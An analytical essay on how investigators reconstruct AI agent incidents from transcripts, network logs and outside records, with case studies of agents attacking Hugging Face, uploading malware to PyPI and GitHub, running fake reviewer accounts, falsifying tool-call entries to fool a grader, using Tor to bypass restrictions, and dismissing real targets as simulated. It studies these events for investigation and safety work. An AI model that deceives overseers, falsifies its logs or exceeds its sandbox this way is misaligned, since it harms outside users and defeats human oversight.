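The models' apparent beliefs also make the test results harder to interpret. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action, it had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but reasoned that the people or organisations it met were bots or actors. A model that acts on such a belief in a test might behave better if it recognised that it was on the real internet. In the original incident, however, Mythos 5 continued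 despite considerable evidence that the internet was real.

Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. None of the eight production models in the table carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs, which shows that the test could detect a model prone to attacking. The zeros still only put an upper limit on each production model's attack rate. With 50 runs per model, for example, that limit would be about 6%.

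### METR and the weeks after release

Public use exposes a model to far more varied tasks than any audit does. METR (2026) took this into account when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The report covered autonomous actions that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR published reviews of two drafts in March and recommends using its review of the February draft.

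In both reviews, METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR also says in both that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use, which had brought no major incidents and no dramatic new demonstrations of what the model could do.

METR does not quantify this effect. *METR's Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) does not include the weeks of public use in its list of evidence, and its detailed objections concern other matters. The clean record seems to have raised METR's confidence in a conclusion it would probably have reached anyway.

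Even so, METR had reasons to want extra support. It thought Opus 4.6 might have recognised when Anthropic was testing it, and it knew of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. It was unsure of the claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals from that assessment. It also thought too much had changed since Opus 4.5 for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the new one, so b in the formula above would be small.

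*METR's Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) found that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing some misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely because of its experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4. The second reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

The weeks of public use are fairly good evidence about capabilities, because many users look for impressive things a new model can do and have good reason to publicise them. Anthropic's own evidence was thin, since it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five of them first answered that the model was likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher soon, or already could. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, which left none of the 16 holding that view.

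The same weeks are much weaker evidence against sabotage. The risks under review included hidden flaws in code that would help a future model, and poisoned training data. Successful sabotage of this kind would cause no visible incident for months. If the chance of a few weeks without incidents is 95% with such sabotage and 99% without it, the likelihood ratio favoring no sabotage is only about 1.04.

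The January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 had already happened, although Anthropic found it only in August. METR's statement was still accurate, because the break-in happened in a test, not in public use. It was also much less serious than the catastrophes under review. But neither organisation knew about it in March, so a model's incident history would have looked cleaner than it was.

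In its review of the March draft, METR advised Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from 10% coverage to closer to 100%, which would make a clean record more informative. If the monitored 10% were a random sample, a single incident would have a 90% chance of falling outside it, and the upper limit on the incident rate from a clean record would be ten times as high as with full coverage.

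## Putting several logs of the same events together

Investigators can often fill the gaps in an agent's transcript from other records of the same events, such as network traffic and the logs of any company whose systems the agent reached. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds documentation of the system and its tools to the list. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) advises people who test agents' hacking skills to keep both network records and transcripts, detailed enough to show promptly when an agent has left its permitted scope.

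A second record can also expose errors in the first. But somebody has to work out which entries describe the same event and in what order the events happened.

### Clocks and identifiers

Suppose the web shop has two records of the afternoon when the agent deleted `orders`. In the transcript, the agent sent the command at 14:07:00 and received the success message at 14:07:02. The database server's log records the deletion at 14:04:31 and an employee's login at 14:05:10. Someone who takes the deletion time from the transcript and the login time from the server's log will conclude that the employee logged in almost two minutes before the deletion, and may well suspect her.

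The server's clock is slow. The server must have run the command after the agent sent it and before the agent got the reply, so

sent − recorded ≤ correction ≤ received − recorded

where the sent and received times come from the agent's clock, the recorded time comes from the server's, and the correction is the amount to add to the server's times. Here it is between 2 minutes 29 seconds and 2 minutes 31 seconds. The login moves to about 14:07:40, which is 40 seconds after the deletion. The employee probably logged in because the shop had stopped taking orders.

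One matched pair of entries gives the clock correction only for that moment. Clocks drift, so a long timeline needs pairs from several points. Records from different companies may also use different time zones, and a log that stores local time without naming the zone can be off by hours.

Matching the entries was easy here because there was only one deletion. Routine commands are harder. If the agent and two employees share an account that sends 20 commands a minute, and the clocks are uncertain by a minute either way, each command in the transcript has about 40 possible matches in the database log. Comparing the wording will rule out most of them, but not identical commands. An identifier solves this if the agent's software attaches it to every command and the database stores it with the command, but the shop has to set this up before the incident.

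### Order without a common clock

Sometimes investigators can establish an order without trusting any clock. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport explained how in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), which he wrote for the designers of computer networks. In his definition, event a *happened before* event b if at least one of these is true:

- a and b occurred in the same process, and a came first.
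- a is the sending of a message, and b is its receipt.
- a happened before some other event that happened before b.

Lamport calls two events *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. This means only that no chain of messages connects them, so they may be hours apart.

Say the shop's agent deletes `orders` and then leaves a note in a shared folder. A second agent reads the note and deletes a backup. A third agent, which has had no contact with the others, deletes another backup. The deletion of `orders` happened before the second agent's deletion, whatever the timestamps are. The third agent's deletion is concurrent with both, so only timestamps can show whether it came before or after either of them. If the clocks are uncertain by five minutes and the third deletion is logged three minutes from another, nobody can tell which of the two came first, and the timeline should leave their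 order open.

Software can record this kind of order as it runs. Each process keeps a counter, raises it by one at every event, and attaches the current value to every message it sends. On receiving a message, a process sets its own counter to

max(own counter, message's counter) + 1

If event a happened before event b, then a has the lower number. But an event with a lower number than b did not necessarily happen before b, because the two may be unrelated.

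Under Lamport's relation, one agent can have influenced another only if a chain of messages, files or other traces leads from the first to the second. Such a chain doesn't prove influence, since the second agent may have ignored what it read.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff reviewed the agent's activity and found that it had proposed a malicious code change to a real project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. The institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

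Agents had been acting outside their task since 25 July. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and was not monitoring the evaluation as it ran. Transcripts containing the evidence had been accumulating for up to three days.

The network alert had an advantage over a monitor that reads transcripts because it did not depend on anything the agent wrote. The agent in the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5, often described the real people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) warns that such reasoning makes misbehaviour harder for monitors to catch, because it seems to justify the action. But only unusual traffic triggers a network alert. The agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and without Tor the same attack might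 have looked like ordinary visits to a popular website.

The institute then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, which covered seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

The 21% is not a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 starts an attack like this unprompted, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. An agent that finds a ready-made fake account doesn't have to think of creating one. To estimate the rate of unprompted attacks, an analyst would have to separate the runs that found such material from those that did not.

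No single transcript contained the whole event. The first agent's transcript could not show what its successors did with the accounts, and theirs could not show how the accounts were created. GitHub had the public posts, but under the names of invented people.

In *Incident Report*, the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces an exchange that shows why investigators needed both kinds of record. Someone warned publicly that the code change contained malware. The agent's account denied it, a second account claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing, and the first account thanked the second for its "independent verification". A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that the agent ran both accounts and planned to delay the second comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". A reader who had only the GitHub comments would see two people disagreeing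 with one.

The outside records in turn corrected the transcript. Mythos 5 called the project's maintainer a "persona", and a reader who had only the transcript might have believed it. The maintainer was a real person, who refused the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the person who gave the warning as a student at the University of Texas at Dallas.

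Some claims about the incident depend on records of what outsiders did. OpenAI describes a server that hosted malicious files on the public internet, and reports no evidence that any real outside system of the relevant kind contacted it. An agent's transcript could show that the server existed, but a log of its visitors would be much better evidence of whether anyone had used it.

Outside records may not last, either. UK AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind, which was the right thing to do for GitHub's users. Anyone who wants to use such posts as evidence has to copy them before they are removed.

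### Two halves of the Hugging Face incident

In the incident that led Anthropic to search its own evaluations, the victim, Hugging Face, and the source, OpenAI, each knew only part of what had happened. Hugging Face cut the intruders off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted detection with revealing the attack. The company knew that someone had broken in, but not that the intruders were OpenAI's agents.

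OpenAI had transcripts in which agents discussed the attack at length. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert about unusual use of credentials set off OpenAI's investigation on 19 July, and the company made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. The credentials were the only identifier that the two companies' logs shared.

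OpenAI had also failed to put its own records together. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI then rebuilt the software that hosted the board, which erased the messages.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

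The agents soon built another board. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July and relies on a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' full reasoning. The board contained 1.2 million entries, but agents had split many files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files once the pieces were put back together.

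About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant them to work separately on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible. The agents used the board to look for a way to fool the automated grader, and attacked Hugging Face mostly in the hope of learning how the grader worked.

The ratio of 700 to 1,200 describes only agents that had already found the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and the investigators did not study the ones that never touched the board.

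With two sources, METR could estimate how much was missing from one of them. It began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR then drew 100 messages from the board at random and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR identified the agent for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and identified it for six, and in a larger sample the share identified was roughly 30%. So the investigators had been working with less than a third of the activity, which OpenAI had selected because it looked like an attack.

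OpenAI then used a much simpler rule and supplied every transcript from the relevant models, exercise and dates that mentioned the board. There were 1,196, some of which METR already had. METR repeated its test with 100 messages. This time it found the exact action behind 93 of them and traced another six to an agent or its script, leaving one with no known author.

METR concludes that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support "well over", since 99 out of 100 is compatible at 95% confidence with a true share of 94.6%. Agents also communicated through other channels, and the test would miss any that used only those, because they would appear neither on the board nor in a search for mentions of it. METR's scans suggest that these channels carried a small minority of the messages.

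Even the transcripts METR had were incomplete. METR estimates that they cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Some stop too early. Others have gaps because an agent's machine reverted to an earlier state. This erased recent entries from the transcript and from the agent's memory, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it saw messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

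### Rebuilding the times and the names

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR reconstructed the action times from moments when an agent saw the time, for example in a web server's reply, and spaced the entries in between evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 and then, 60 entries later, 14:30, the twentieth entry would get the time 14:10. But if the first of those entries was a program that ran for 25 minutes, the twentieth entry's true time would be closer to 14:27.

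To test the method, METR hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly measured the method where it works best, as METR acknowledges. METR also checked 20 reconstructed times against exact ones from OpenAI and found the reconstructions correct to within a few minutes.

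Such times are good enough to show that the attack grew on 11 July, but not to show which of two agents acted first if they were a minute apart. METR found one apparent case of tampering that seemed to predate the message board. It suspects that the transcript was out of order, that the time was badly wrong, or that the event was not tampering.

The two published timelines differ in some details. METR's timeline says an agent gained the ability to run commands on Hugging Face's servers at around 16:00 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI's timeline quotes an agent that put its success at 17:24:54, without a time zone. These may be two different successes. The accounts also differ on how many Hugging Face credentials were found. METR's gives two working credentials and OpenAI's gives 14, perhaps because they count different stages of the search.

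Even a correct order of events does not establish who influenced whom. An agent created the first clear personal mailbox on the board on the evening of 9 July, and another agent created one about five hours later. In its reasoning, the second agent described the mailbox as its own new idea, so METR believes that this agent invented mailboxes independently. A later agent opened somebody else's mailbox, wrote that it would use the new convention, and made one for itself. In that case, the records contain the link that Lamport's definition requires.

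Agents' names also caused problems. METR at first took "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on its third visit that it was an agent's name. Any agent could post under any name, and one admitted to having impersonated another by accident. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages, a tiny share of the total. METR also found an agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Tracing the messages back to transcripts made METR more confident in the names.

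### Falsified entries

The agents wrongly believed the grader would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained their answers in the permitted way. So many looked for ways to make the transcripts misleading, and some succeeded. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears in the transcript with the output "SPOOFTEST".

At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7.4%) contained one or more falsified tool calls, which METR's summary gives as roughly 7%. This is the share of transcripts affected, not the share of all entries that were false. Every case METR found was a small test and easy to recognise.

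The true share is probably somewhat higher, because METR's search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. An earlier search for deception had missed all of the falsified tool calls.

METR cannot exclude subtler falsification, which might leave no trace in a transcript. It argues that the crude tests it saw are far from completely hidden tampering, and that it would have expected to find some cases in between. This argument is reasonable, but the search missed some of the crude cases, which weakens it.

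The falsified entries weaken some claims more than others. The agents wanted to look as if they had solved their tasks honestly, so an entry that shows an honest solution is suspect. They had no obvious reason to invent an attack on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had its own evidence of one. The finding that hundreds of agents joined the attack therefore holds up fairly well, though the exact number depends on AI models' reading of the transcripts. The falsification greatly weakens any claim that a particular agent did nothing harmful in a particular hour, because the recorded commands may not be the ones that ran.

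The agents' written reasoning was some help. METR looked for agents trying to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the grader and found no evidence of it, and agents often remarked on their tests as they ran them. But the reasoning is part of the same transcript, so a better check is to look for a command's effect somewhere else. One agent ran a command that should have created a file, found no file, and so confirmed that the transcript was wrong.

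The copy of the message board may also be incomplete or altered. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access that probably let them delete or edit messages, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed, and it considers a material alteration unlikely.

### When agreement between logs counts

Agreement between two logs can be very strong evidence. Suppose the web shop wants to know whether the agent or an employee on the same account sent the deletion command, and the odds that it was the agent are 1 to 4 before anyone reads the logs. The transcript contains the command, which is ten times as likely if the agent sent it. The network log shows traffic from the agent's machine to the database at the right moment, and that is also ten times as likely if the agent sent the command. If the two logs go wrong independently of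 each other, the combined likelihood ratio is

10 × 10 = 100

and the odds rise to 100 to 4, or about 96%.

Now suppose the second log is a dashboard that copies its entries from the transcript. Whenever the command is in the transcript, it will be on the dashboard as well, whoever sent it. The dashboard adds nothing, the ratio stays at 10, and the odds are 10 to 4, or about 71%. The general rule is

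ratio for both = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

and for a copy the last term is 1.

Most pairs of logs are somewhere between these extremes, because they share some source of error. Say that each log names the agent 90% of the time when the agent sent the command and 9% of the time when it didn't. Five of those nine percentage points come from a fault that affects both logs, such as a list of accounts that confuses the agent with an employee. Both logs will then wrongly name the agent about 5.2% of the time, where independent logs would do so only 0.81% of the time. The combined ratio is

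0.9² / 0.052 ≈ 16

which is not much better than one log. Adding more logs with the same fault can never raise the ratio above 1/0.05, or 20. The shop would do better to look for a single record that doesn't use the faulty list.

Published reports can share sources in the same way. OpenAI and METR released their accounts of the Hugging Face incident on the same day, and the two accounts agree on most points. But METR's investigation partly informed OpenAI's report, and METR took some technical details of the attack from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) repeats the figure of more than 7% for falsified transcripts, but Greenblatt was one of the three investigators, so this is the same finding.

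The end of the attack is better corroborated. Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on 13 July, and in METR's transcripts, agents found that their Hugging Face credentials no longer worked. Because one record comes from the company and the other from the agents, it is hard to think of an error that would have produced both.

The fake reviewer on GitHub was an attempt to pass off one source as two. If the maintainer had believed that the two accounts belonged to different people, the reviewer's approval would have looked like independent evidence that the code was safe.

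### Logs that reveal tampering

A *hash chain* makes it possible to detect later changes to a log. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. Each fingerprint in the chain covers the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

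fingerprint n = H(fingerprint n−1, entry n)

If someone changes the 14:07 entry in the shop's log from a deletion to a harmless lookup, an auditor who recalculates the chain will find that the fingerprints of that entry and every later one no longer match.

An intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate the chain as well, so the operator has to store some fingerprints where the intruder can't reach them. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who proposed linking records in this way in 1991, later founded a company that published its fingerprints in the *New York Times*. If the operator sends a fingerprint to another organisation every ten minutes, an intruder can secretly rewrite or delete only the entries made since the last one was sent.

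This would have helped with the message board. If OpenAI had stored fingerprints of the board up to 13 July where the agents couldn't reach them, METR could have checked whether anyone had altered those messages before OpenAI copied them a week later.

The chain would not have helped with the falsified tool calls, because those entries were already false when the software wrote them, and the chain would only have preserved them. A chain also cannot reveal events that were never logged, such as an agent's actions on a server that nobody was recording.

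The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows what can happen when people treat a computer's record as correct by default. Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, showed shortfalls in local branches' accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, for offences such as theft and false accounting. For most of that period, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Fujitsu's detailed logs might have shown a fault, but in many cases the prosecution never obtained them. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

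Horizon's figures would show a shortfall whether someone had stolen money or a software fault had produced a false debt, so the shortfall did little to show which had happened. The presumption favoured theft by treating a fault as very unlikely before anyone had looked for one. Printing the figures at both the branch and headquarters would not have helped the defendants, because both copies came from Horizon.

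## Testing rival explanations of one record

A prosecutor in a Horizon case could learn of a software fault and still blame theft by assuming that the fault had not affected that branch. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this way of saving a hypothesis in 1906. He argued that nobody tests a hypothesis on its own, because a prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, either the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine went further, arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this problem *underdetermination*, because the evidence does not determine a single explanation.

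Such rescues are sometimes correct. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they assumed another planet was responsible, named it Vulcan and looked for it for decades. Vulcan does not exist, and Mercury's path became evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's. Both assumptions were good science because astronomers could check them.

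An explanation that needs extra assumptions to fit the evidence also loses support relative to rivals that don't need them, and likelihoods can measure how much. Suppose the web shop blames a mix-up for the loss of `orders`, and a critic points to the lookup that returned an order from that morning. A defender replies that test databases sometimes hold fresh entries, which explains such a lookup in 10% of mix-ups. The critic then finds a recent customer complaint in the same database, and the defender suggests that someone copied it there for testing. If that happens in 20% of the mix-ups with such a lookup, both findings occur together in only 2% of all mix-ups. A mix-up is still possible, but if a rival explanation predicted both findings with certainty, its odds relative to the mix-up would have risen by a factor of 50.

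### Comparing explanations side by side

Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, described the *analysis of competing hypotheses* in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He thought analysts tend to settle on the explanation that seems most likely and then collect evidence that fits it, without noticing that most of this evidence fits the other explanations too. He compared such evidence to a patient's fever, which shows that the patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

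In Heuer's method, the analyst lists all the reasonable explanations and makes a table with a column for each and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst works along the rows, asking how much more likely each item is under some explanations than others, and drops items that are equally likely under all of them. The analyst tries to eliminate explanations rather than confirm a favourite. Finally, the analyst identifies the few items the conclusion depends on and considers what would follow if one were wrong or faked.

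The method is sensible, but there is little evidence that it makes analysts more accurate. In an experiment published in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned some of 50 intelligence analysts to use it. They found mixed evidence on whether it reduced the tendency to favour one explanation, and signs that it could make judgements less consistent. Analysts also often fill the table with marks for "consistent" and "inconsistent", which give a weak clue the same weight as a decisive one. Using probabilities avoids this problem, as long as everyone remembers how the analysts arrived at them.

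### Anthropic's two accounts of one transcript

In one of Anthropic's hacking exercises, Claude Mythos 5 had to steal a piece of text from a fictional company. Its instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. A document in the exercise mentioned a software package that one of the company's staff regularly installed. Nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model decided to register the name, upload malicious code under it and wait for someone to install it.

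The model needed more than 1,300 actions to do so. It tried a long list of email providers, searched for a phone number, tried to get money to pay for one, and eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that test new packages. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database.

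The model mostly described the internet as simulated. At action 81 it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. In the same action, it then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was a simulation. It did not recognise the genuine authorities that had certified its connections, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign of staging. When the security companies' scanners installed the package, it described them as scripted actors. The model rescued its hypothesis in the way Duhem described, by treating each sign that the internet was real as a feature of a more elaborate simulation.

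On 30 July Anthropic wrote that Claude had "believed", arguably reasonably, that it was dealing with parts of the simulation. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but said that the lengths to which Mythos 5 had gone fell short of ideal behaviour. UK AISI was more careful when it disclosed its own incident with the same model five days later. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

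On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its explanation. It wrote that it should not have relied only on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed, and attributed the error to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. It now blamed *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and *recklessness*, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could do harm. The transcript had not changed since July, but Anthropic had now run experiments on it.

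### What each explanation predicts

Three explanations are worth comparing. In an honest mistake, the model weighed the evidence fairly but wrongly concluded that its targets were not real, and it would have stopped if it had concluded that they were. In biased reasoning, the goal of finishing the task distorted how the model read the evidence, but clear enough evidence could still have stopped it. In indifference, the model would have acted the same way whether or not its targets were real, and its remarks about simulations had no effect on what it did.

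The percentages below are invented. They give the probability of each result if the explanation at the top of the column is right.

| Possible result | Honest mistake | Biased reasoning | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model keeps writing that the internet is simulated | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Copies of the model that see the same tool outputs on their own judge most of them to be real | 30% | 80% | 60% |
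| Added signs of reality change what the model writes but not what it does | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| A plain statement that the target is real stops it | 90% | 60% | 10% |

The evidence in the top row was most of what Anthropic had in July. It slightly favours both an honest mistake and biased reasoning over indifference, but the likelihood ratio between the first two is 1, so reading more of the transcript could not have separated them, however often the model repeated the statement.

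### Why a correlation in the logs is not enough

Logs often show how an agent got its result, but finding out why usually takes an experiment. Kirgis and colleagues accept this, though they also write that "only logs reveal how and why".

In Anthropic's simulated replication of the incident, for example, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. That conclusion may have led to the harm. But the drive to finish the task could also have produced both the harm and the excuse for it, or an unconvincing environment could have made the models both more suspicious and more careless.

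An example with invented numbers shows how misleading such a correlation can be. The web shop has logs of 2,000 sessions. In 1,000 of them the databases had confusing names, and the agent wrote that something looked like test data in 80% of these sessions and deleted live data in 10%. In the other 1,000 the names were clear, and the figures were 10% and 1%. Within each group, deletions were equally common with and without the remark. In the logs as a whole,

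P(deletion, given the remark) = (80 + 1) / 900 = 9%

P(deletion, given no remark) = (20 + 9) / 1,100 ≈ 2.6%

The remark has no effect on the risk of deletion, although it seems to more than triple it. The agent would delete live data in 5.5% of sessions whether the shop inserted the remark into every session or removed it from every session. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of deletion with the remark inserted as P(deletion | do(remark)), where "do" means that somebody sets the remark rather than merely observing it. This differs from P(deletion | remark), the probability when the remark is merely observed, because confusing names cause both the remark and the deletions.

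Resampling comes close to an intervention in Pearl's sense, which he writes with the "do" operator. The researcher decides which reruns start from the edited transcript and which from the original, so no hidden feature of the session can explain a difference between the two groups.

### What the tests on Mythos 5 found

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was on the real internet. Researchers showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled outputs as a sign of the real internet only three times, or about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

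The copies had the same training as the model in the incident, so a learned habit of assuming simulations can't explain the gap by itself. But the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. An honest reader of that instruction would also need more evidence to believe the internet was real. Suppose the instruction makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each output is three times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After five independent outputs, the odds are 3⁵ to 99, or about 2.5 to 1, in favour of the real internet.

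The model saw far more than five outputs, but they were not independent, because a complete replica of the internet would produce all of them. An honest reader should therefore have asked how likely it was that anyone had built such a replica for one exercise. A fairer test would give the copies the original instructions along with each output.

The researchers then edited the transcript just before the model committed to uploading the package. They added signs that the internet was real, such as details of genuine certificates, and reran five turns. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, it wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

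This is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake by a careful agent. The word "might" is consistent with a sincere belief that the target is probably simulated and possibly real. But an agent that sees even a 10% chance that it is attacking strangers ought to stop and check, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. The experiment is therefore better evidence of recklessness than of biased reasoning.

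A stronger edit put a line in the tool output identifying the host as live on the public internet and not a replica. With this edit, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, and in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This is evidence that the model was not completely indifferent to whether the host was real. However, real tool output rarely includes such a line, so the model may have treated it as a warning from the people running the exercise.

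If the results had been independent of one another, the invented table would now give

honest mistake: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.024

biased reasoning: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216

indifference: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.032

Someone who started out thinking all three explanations equally likely would now put biased reasoning at 79%, indifference at 12% and an honest mistake at 9%. Someone who had thought an honest mistake ten times as likely as either rival would still put it at 49%, with biased reasoning at 44%. The results also depend on how often an indifferent model would treat the inserted line as a warning and obey it. If that were 30% of the time instead of 10%, indifference would rise from 12% to 29%, given equal starting odds. The tests make an honest mistake much less plausible, but they are much weaker at separating biased reasoning from indifference, and a model could have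 some of each.

The model may also have kept attacking for a simpler reason that the table leaves out, which is that it tends to continue whatever it has been doing. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. A model with this tendency could go on attacking without much reasoning, biased or not, about what was real.

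### How much the experiments can bear

Momentum also complicates the experiments. Each rerun starts from a transcript that may already contain harmful steps, so some of the misbehaviour may come from the model continuing them. Anthropic acknowledges that its edits and simulated tool outputs cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment.

In reruns from the same point in the transcript, the same model acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time in one experiment and went ahead about 77% of the time in another. The experiments covered different numbers of turns and apparently counted different things. The difference in rates supports Anthropic's advice to trust its AI graders more for comparisons within an experiment than for any single rate.

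Anthropic also used two interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity. The first found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, only 1.4 times the 8.2% in matched text. The second describes internal activity in sentences, and it produced a "this is real" signal at 44 of the 234 actions that explicitly called the environment simulated. But this tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often such signals appear in a comparison group. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, which seems right.

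### What a model's own explanation is worth

People are also unreliable at reporting their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

A model's stated reason is evidence to the extent that the model would have written something else if its real reason had been different. By that standard, Mythos 5's remark that attacking the real PyPI would not be okay is more useful than its many references to a simulation. The remark fits badly with what the model later did, and it rules out the explanation that the model did not know such an attack was wrong.

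Researchers can also check whether an answer changes for reasons unrelated to its truth. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Whether operators read the note has no bearing on whether PyPI is real, so at least some of the answers were not straightforward reports. The effect is modest, and the offer of privacy may have suggested that the researchers expected a confession.

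The answers also changed during the run. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to between 1% and 2% when asked why it was continuing, although it had learned nothing new about the target.

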